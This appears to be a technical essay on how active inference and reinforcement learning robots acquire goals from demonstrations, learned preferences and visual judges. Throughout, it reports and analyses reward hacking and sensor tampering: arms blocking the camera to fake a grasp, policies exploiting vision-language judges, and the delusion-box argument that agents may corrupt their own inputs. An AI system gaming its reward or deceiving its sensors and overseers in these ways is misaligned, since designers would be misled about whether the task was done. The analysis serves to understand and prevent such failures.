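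DreamerV3 never opened the robosuite door in the 2024 R-AIF tests, but in 2026, with five demonstrations and a term for imitating them, it succeeded 98% of the time. Its success rate at lifting the block rose from 0% to 62%. The two studies differ in other ways, including what the robot could observe, but the demonstrations probably account for much of R-AIF's advantage on these tasks.

Two real arms then learned for 125 episodes each. MYOE picked up a block 89% of the time, compared with 78% to 81% for the other methods. It reached a target position 34% of the time, compared with 29% for PPO with imitation, 17% for DreamerV3 with imitation and 0% for behaviour cloning. The difference between 34% and 29% could easily be due to chance, because each method had four runs and the top two each had a standard deviation of 11 points.

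The comparison with DreamerV3 is good evidence for MYOE as a whole, but again there was no ablation of the regret term, the blended predictions or the environment's reward.

### What the designer still supplies

Both systems keep an environment reward in the score that the robot maximises (r in R-AIF's formula and r₁ in MYOE's). The earlier agent in *Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule* (Noel, van Hoof and Millidge, 2021) depended on rewards even more, because it could learn its prior preference directly from them when writing one by hand wasn't feasible.

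For R-AIF and MYOE, the designer has to supply:

- demonstrations, from five episodes per task for MYOE to about 40 for R-AIF's robosuite tasks
- a test that decides whether the robot has succeeded
- a reward
- weights and settings, such as how fast R-AIF's scores shrink, how many predictions MYOE blends and how strongly it imitates the demonstrator

The reward adds little work in these experiments because it only restates the success test. In the R-AIF study's Meta-World tasks, for example, the reward is 0 when the robot has achieved the goal and −1 otherwise. The demonstrations show the robot what progress looks like, so the designer doesn't have to write the kind of shaping terms that led robot arms to flip their brick or keep holding it. This saves work on any task that a person or another program can demonstrate.

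The designer still has to choose how to weigh reward against preference. R-AIF adds them with equal weight. A state that achieves the goal gets one extra point of reward, so it scores higher than a state that doesn't unless its similarity to the preferred state is lower by more than 1 (ignoring information gain). Similarity only ranges from −1 to 1, so it could never outweigh a reward ten times larger. A designer who rescaled the reward for some other reason could change this balance without noticing.

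### Learning what an expert sees next

Shin, Kim and Hwang's *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* removes the environment reward from the objective. The preference is instead a prediction of what an expert would observe next, given the robot's current observation. A network learns this prediction from 5,000 pairs of successive observations.

A local preference favours the expert's next state, while a global preference favours the final goal at every step. In the mountain car problem, suppose the car is at position −0.5, the goal is at 0.5, and the global preference is a bell curve around the goal with a standard deviation of 0.3. Ignoring a constant, the log preference is −5.6 for staying put and −6.7 for backing up to −0.6, so the global preference discourages backing up, which the car has to do to reach the goal. If the car is already rolling backwards, the expert's next position might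 be −0.52, give or take 0.01. Under this local preference, continuing to −0.52 scores 0 and moving forward to −0.48 scores −8.

Shin, Kim and Hwang then turn the preference into a reward:

R = ln p(o′ | o) + ln [q(s′ | o′) / p(s′ | s, a)]

The first term is the log preference for the next observation o′, given the current observation o. The second is the information gained about the new state s′. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the total of these rewards, because expected free energy then behaves like a value function with the sign reversed.

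This makes the method a form of inverse reinforcement learning, where many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, including one that gives zero everywhere. Shin, Kim and Hwang say their method avoids this problem by defining the goal as whatever the expert tends to observe next, which the recordings determine. But this definition can include the expert's habits as well as their purpose. If an expert always carries a cup around a chair, the learned preference favours the detour even after somebody removes the chair, whereas a reward for getting the cup onto the shelf would not.

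The tests covered the mountain car, balancing a pole, and swinging up a jointed pole. On the mountain car, the agent learned almost nothing with a global preference, but the learned preference worked. Unlike the two later studies, this one included ablations. Removing the information term made no significant difference, and the agent at first learned pole balancing faster without it. Training the agent's other networks on the expert's recordings helped with two of the three problems.

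Shin, Kim and Hwang's method needed far fewer episodes than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard alternative, and did better on both problems where they compared the two. Behaviour cloning did about as well as their method on the mountain car and better at balancing the pole. They acknowledge that the problems were simple and that learning was unstable.

The experts in the study were trained reinforcement learning agents from a public collection, so a reward function had shaped the demonstrations even though the new agent never received one. A human demonstrator would remove that dependence. The study shows that an agent can learn such tasks from a preference alone.

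### Preferences from an agent's own experience

Sajid and colleagues studied agents that have no expert to learn from. According to Shin, Kim and Hwang, these agents form preferences by interacting with their environment and can learn how to behave without any reward signal. They work with a limited set of states and observations, so they can store what they learn in tables of numbers.

To see what this could mean for a robot, suppose the cup-placing arm starts with one imaginary sighting of the cup in each place, adds a count every time it sees the cup, and uses the proportions as its preference. In its first ten clumsy attempts, the cup ends up on the floor seven times, on the table twice and on the shelf once. The preference is now 0.62 for the floor, 0.23 for the table and 0.15 for the shelf. The arm acts to make this come true, so it drops more cups, which strengthens its preference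 for the floor. (This is a deliberately simple rule, not the one Sajid and colleagues used.)

It is hard to say whose goal this is. The designer chose the learning rule, but the arm's preference for the floor came from early accidents. The preference guides the arm's behaviour, so in that sense it is the arm's own, but it does not help the person who wanted the cup on the shelf. For the arm to form useful preferences, a designer would have to build some in beforehand, as natural selection does in living things, or control the arm's early experience.

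R-AIF and MYOE also learn preferences from their own attempts, but the success test determines which attempts count. The designer therefore still sets the goal, as long as the test identifies what the designer wanted.

### Flawed demonstrations

Learning a preference from demonstrations avoids some of the mistakes people make when writing one, but it can also copy flaws in the demonstrations. The experimenters tested this on the real arms by deliberately recording poor demonstrations in which, for example, the arm shook before picking up the block. MYOE still succeeded more often than the other methods. The experimenters didn't repeat the test with clean demonstrations, so we don't know how much harm the flaws did.

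Shaking is also a flaw the reward can help correct, because it wastes time the arm could spend on the block. Suppose instead that a person carries the cup low across an empty table in all five demonstrations. If there is now a vase on the table, R-AIF's similarity term and MYOE's penalty for departing from the demonstrated actions would both favour the same low path. A reward for getting the cup onto the shelf would not lead the robot to raise its arm unless hitting the vase would stop the cup from getting there. None of these studies tested a flaw that the success test couldn't detect.

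### Wrong success labels

None of them tried a faulty success test either. The way R-AIF trains suggests that such a test could do a lot of damage, because the same error would affect both the reward and the preference.

Suppose the test makes the same mistake as DeepMind's reward and accepts a flipped brick as a lifted one. In 1,000 attempts, the arm flips the brick 20 times and lifts it 10 times, and the test passes all 30. Adding six demonstrations gives 36 recorded successes, 56% of which are flips. R-AIF draws half of its training data from the successes and half from all attempts. If the episodes are equally long, flips make up about 29% of the training data, although the arm flipped the brick in only 2% of its attempts.

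The opposite error should affect MYOE less. If the test misses a real success, perhaps because the arm hides the cup from the camera, MYOE's preference model ignores the episode, while R-AIF's learns to avoid the states that led to it.

R-AIF also counts an attempt as successful if the robot achieves the goal at least once. If the arm puts the cup on the shelf and then knocks it off, the steps that got it there keep their positive scores, and the steps that knocked it off score 0 instead of a negative number. In tasks that continue after the first success, the environment's reward falls as soon as the cup leaves the shelf, which discourages knocking it off. Removing the reward from R-AIF would therefore remove a safeguard against an imprecise label.

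### Unfamiliar situations

A preference network outputs a preference for any image, even one unlike its training images. The tests with moving goals show that MYOE can often adapt its preference to new positions of familiar objects. Its low success rate at reaching a point suggests that this adaptation has limits, though the policy or the world model could also be causing the failures.

The studies didn't test the robots in new rooms or with new kinds of objects. As with learned image similarity, an arm might choose a familiar shelf instead of the right one, and the designer couldn't detect this by inspecting the network.

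A designer could, however, look at pictures of the preferred states. Nguyen and colleagues used the world model to turn R-AIF's predictions into images, which show what the robot is aiming for at each step of pressing a button or driving up the hill. Someone could take the arm into a new kitchen and check these images before letting it move. This would probably reveal a preference for the wrong shelf, but not one for gripping the cup too hard. The images may also be less reliable in the new kitchen, because the world model that generates them wasn't trained on it either.

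## Preferred observations reached without the intended result

A preference over observations covers only what the robot's sensors report, so a robot may be able to produce the right report without the right result. The best-known robot to do something like this had a learned reward, not a prior preference. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without writing a reward function by hand. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip that came closer to the goal, and the system looked for the reward function that best explained these choices. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, and they took less than an hour of the person's time. (The preferences in the title are these choices between clips, not probability distributions.)

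Another robot was supposed to grasp objects but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing the clips couldn't judge the depth of the scene, so the reward function learned from their comparisons also rewarded apparent grasps. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to estimate.

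A preference over camera images can lead to the same error. If the goal is a photograph of a hand around an object, an image of a hand in front of the object may match it almost as well, because the gap between the hand and the object affects the match only if it changes the image.

### False positives from vision models

Vision-language models now often do the judging that people did in 2017, and they make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* describes a video that ends with a robot holding a toy monkey above a towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave the robot five points out of five for putting the monkey on the towel. The same model gave only two points to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

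Training can teach a robot to repeat behavior that is occasionally mistaken for success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to reward a simulated arm for fitting a nut onto a peg. The model often detected success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut. In five training runs, the rewards rose but the arm never completed the task.

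Gumbsch and colleagues reduced these errors by rewriting the instruction to the judge. A second model proposes new wordings, and the system tests each one on a few demonstrations in which a person has marked the moment of success. The score for each wording gives the rate of correctly rejected failures 100 times as much weight as the rate of correctly recognised successes. The robots learned better with the rewritten instructions. Because this weighting can also produce an instruction that makes the judge reject everything, the system repeats the search from several starting points.

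In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), robots started with random movements and tried to learn 40 tasks from a model's estimates of their progress. When the estimates came from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading general models at the time, the robots often increased the estimate without doing the task. They reached a success rate of 50% on only seven tasks with GPT-5 and five with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 24 with a model that Schroeder and colleagues had trained on both good and bad attempts. The models' typical mistakes included misreading objects that were partly out of view and giving credit to a hand that was merely close to its target.

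When Schroeder and colleagues trained their judge only on expert videos, robots exploited its errors much more often, because states that looked close to the goal received high scores. Learned preferences could have the same problem. MYOE's preference model, for example, is trained only on successful episodes, so its training data contains no near misses labelled as failures.

### Success and error can rise together

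A designer might expect to notice such errors because the robot stops succeeding. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, show that this isn't always so. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a visual judge called Robometer, and then ran the trained policies on a real arm. These are the results from 120 real attempts per row:

| Source of the reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
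| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before this training) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Visual judge | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Visual judge with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The judge ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time overall, but above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. The overall figure was higher because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

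An example with invented scores shows why both outcomes become more common. Suppose the judge gives 0.8 for the right drawer, 0.75 for the wrong one and 0.2 for other failures. Training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by the exponential of its score, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. If the robot starts with 17% successes and 14% wrong drawers, these rise to about 25% and 20%, while other failures become less common.

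Luo and colleagues corrected the images by having the simulator redraw each attempt with every object the instruction didn't name back in its starting position. The wrong drawer then appears untouched, so opening it earns no credit.

A reward based on the simulator's record of the drawer's true state also avoided the problem. So a designer can define a goal in terms of states instead of images and still use a reward. Outside a simulator, however, the robot has to infer the drawer's state from its sensors.

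### Grasping the object or blocking the view

An example with invented numbers shows how an active inference arm could end up blocking its camera. Each image either looks like a successful grasp or doesn't, and the designer gives "looks grasped" a preferred probability of 0.95. A real attempt succeeds 60% of the time. The image looks right after 95% of successes and 10% of failures, so the model predicts a right-looking image with probability

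0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61

The arm can also hold its hand in front of the object. It never grasps the object this way, but it gets the preferred observation 90% of the time.

The preference part of the score is 1.20 for grasping and 0.35 for blocking. After a real attempt, the image also helps the arm find out whether the grasp worked, and this information gain is worth 0.42. Blocking yields no information about the grasp, because the model already predicts that the object won't be in the hand. The expected free energies are therefore

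G(grasp) = 1.20 − 0.42 = 0.78

G(block) = 0.35 − 0 = 0.35

The arm chooses the lower value, so it blocks the view. Its model of the object is correct, but the preference doesn't cover whether the object is in the hand. A reward maximiser that used the log preference as its reward would make the same choice, because it would get −1.20 for grasping and −0.35 for blocking.

Sharpening the preference stopped the other arm from tossing its cup, but it makes this problem worse. At a preferred probability of 0.999, grasping scores 2.28 and blocking 0.69. If the designer lowers the probability below about 0.81, the arm grasps, but only because a real attempt provides more information. Greater skill is a better remedy, since with the original preference the arm grasps once it succeeds in more than about 83% of its attempts. The error is therefore most likely when the task is still difficult for the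 robot.

The ambiguity term does little to prevent this either. It penalises images that the model can't predict, but a misleading image can be perfectly predictable. If blocking looked right every time, its ambiguity would be zero and its score would fall to 0.05.

Suppose the designer puts the 0.95 on the state "grasped" instead. The score becomes the divergence between predicted and preferred states, plus the ambiguity. Grasping scores 0.81 and blocking 3.32, so the arm tries to pick up the object. This works because the model predicts different states for the two actions, even though the images they produce look alike.

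### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) makes the general argument that a capable agent may interfere with its own inputs. In its thought experiment, a "delusion box" sits between the agent's sensors and the world, and the agent can program the box to replace incoming observations with any others. A robot could do a crude version of this by putting its hand over its camera lens or a printed photograph in front of it.

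They consider several idealised agents that have explored enough to suspect that such a box exists. One of them has a goal defined entirely by its observations, much like a robot with a preference over camera images. The value of reaching this goal halves with every step of delay. Suppose the real task takes 10 steps, while the box could display the right observations in 3. If P is the probability that the box exists, using it is worth at least

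P × 2⁻³

and doing the task is worth 2⁻¹⁰. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

A reward maximiser uses the box to set its reward to the maximum. An agent that only tries to predict its inputs uses it to make them perfectly predictable, which is a version of the dark room. But an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone most of the time, because observations it has programmed teach it little about the world.

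Active inference combines a preference with a drive for information, so the argument isn't enough to predict what a robot using it would do. In the grasping example, blocking scored 0.85 better on the preference and 0.42 worse on information. The designer determines which difference is larger by setting the preference precision.

Ring and Orseau argue for their results rather than prove them rigorously, and their ideal agents would need more computation than any machine could perform. A real robot arm with a small set of movements may have no way to alter its inputs, but if it can reach its own camera, it doesn't need to be very capable to alter them.

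*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out a partial safeguard. An agent that uses the same observations for its goal and for choosing its actions loses useful information when it corrupts them. For example, an arm that covers its camera too early can no longer see where to move. This safeguard applies to an active inference arm that plans with the same camera its preferences are defined on, but less to a robot whose reward comes from a separate camera. It also doesn't help at the end of a task, when the arm no longer needs to see.

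### Goals on inferred states

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard answered the delusion box argument by proposing to define an agent's goal on the world state it infers, not directly on its observations. An agent would then gain nothing by taping a picture of a diamond to its lens, as long as it still inferred that it had no diamond.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* examines when this works for reward maximisers, and the three conditions it gives also make sense for preferences. The reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. The observations have to show at least sometimes whether the task is progressing. The agent has to judge plans by its current model, so that it has no reason to change the model to get a better score.

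In the paper's example, an agent collects diamonds in a grid and can stick fake ones to its camera. It sees the real diamonds before it adds any fakes, and it can remove the fakes later. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a model that is learning to predict future observations. This would help much less if the fakes could never come off.

Active inference researchers have developed their own form of state-based goals. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) distinguish preferences over outcomes, which the agent observes, from "intended states", which it must infer. To reach an intended state, the agent works backwards from it to find the states that can still lead there. It then heavily penalizes plans that lead elsewhere.

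In one test, an agent had to move four balls between three towers to form a target arrangement. Two versions of the agent were compared, and each evaluated only its next move. The version with preferences over outcomes alone couldn't solve problems that needed five or more moves, while the version with an intended state solved all 100 problems.

Friston and colleagues present intended states as a way to plan efficiently, not as a safety measure, and they keep preferences over outcomes alongside them. In a maze, an agent headed for a target location while a preference discouraged it from entering black squares. The agent took a shortcut across a black square when the preference favoured white squares by about 2.7 to 1, but went around at about 55 to 1. A robot designer could similarly specify the result as a state and use preferences over sensor readings to discourage hazards, but would still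 have to decide how strong to make those preferences.

The method needs precise goals and precise knowledge of which states can follow which. Friston and colleagues say that an unexplainable neural network couldn't act intentionally in their sense, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states. This is a serious limitation for robots that learn their states from camera images. Their designers may have specified the goal as an image because nobody knows which numbers inside the network represent "grasped".

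### When the model or the state is wrong

Defining the goal as a preferred state helps the grasping arm only if its model can recognise a blocked view. Suppose the model has no variable for a hand in front of the lens and treats every image as an ordinary view. Blocking the lens makes the image look right 90% of the time. Ordinary views would look right that often if the object were in the hand about 94% of the time, so the model wrongly learns that blocking the lens produces a successful grasp at that rate.

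Under the preference for the state "grasped", blocking now scores 0.21 and a real attempt scores 0.81, so the arm blocks the view again. With this model, it will do so whenever the predicted success rate of blocking is above the 60% rate for real attempts.

This version of the error, with a preference over states and a faulty model, is harder to detect because the model predicts a successful grasp. When the preference was over images, an operator could inspect the arm's plan and see that the model predicted an empty hand. The real arm that released a ball it had never picked up had a similar problem, though wrong predictions caused it rather than a blocked camera.

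Another sensor can help. Suppose a pressure sensor in the fingers registers contact in 90% of successful grasps and 5% of other cases. An image that looks right favours a grasp by 9.5 to 1, and a reading of no contact counts against it by the same factor. The two cancel out, so the arm no longer assigns a high probability to having the object. A designer could also include the pressure reading in a preference over observations or in a reward function, so this protection doesn't depend on using states.

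*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that goals on inferred states require an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious problems anyway. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. This is a reasonable reply if the model is bad in general, but a robot's model may be accurate in ordinary views and fail only when the hand covers the lens. The preference then favours covering the lens, which makes the model fail.

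The designer can also define the state wrongly. If "grasped" means that the object is between the fingers, the arm can satisfy the preference by holding its open hand around the object. If the state in the drawer task is "a drawer is open", opening the wrong drawer counts as success, even if the robot perceives the drawers accurately.

A correct definition can also become wrong after retraining. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* gives the example of two models that represent the same belief, 90% confidence in one of two states, as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If a designer replaces one model with the other and keeps the old goal, the agent will pursue the opposite result. This is unlikely when a person has named the states, but it could happen with the unnamed numbers inside a neural network.

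### A belief pulled towards the goal

There seems to be no documented case of an active inference robot deceiving its own sensors. The closest problem is that some active inference controllers bias the robot's belief.

In the usual controller for robot arms, the attractor prior pulls the belief about the arm's current position towards the target. *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simulated arm that hits an obstacle. One joint had a target of −0.200 radians and got stuck at −0.355. The sensor measured this position correctly, but the belief settled at −0.304, about a third of the way from the real position to the target.

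This case shows that a goal on an inferred state can interfere with the inference itself. It isn't a delusion box, because the sensor reading was accurate. Suppose a program counts a movement as finished when the belief is within 0.12 radians of the target. It would accept this movement because the belief is 0.104 radians away, even though the joint is 0.155 radians away. A check on the sensor reading would reject it.

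The bias can also cause false alarms. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2021) explains that a robot can detect broken sensors by checking how far their readings differ from its belief. When the goal changes suddenly or an obstacle stops the arm, the biased belief differs from the readings even though the sensors work. If the designer sets a strict limit on this difference, the robot may wrongly conclude that a sensor has failed.

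Baioumy and colleagues fixed this by moving the goal out of the prior on the arm's position and into a separate distribution over its actions. The arm then estimates its position without reference to the goal. In 100 simulated movements with collisions, the typical error in this estimate fell from 0.17 radians to 0.0005. The new controller also overshot its target much less after a collision, partly because it limited the build-up of motor commands while the arm was stuck, but the original controller ended up closer to its target.

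The absence of a documented case of sensor deception is only weak evidence that preferences prevent it. Few active inference robots have pursued preferences over camera images, and those robots had limited ways to interfere with the camera. For instance, Fujii and Murata's arm chose among 64 movements learned from people moving balls and lids. It may not have had a movement that hid the scene, so its trials can't show whether it would have used one.
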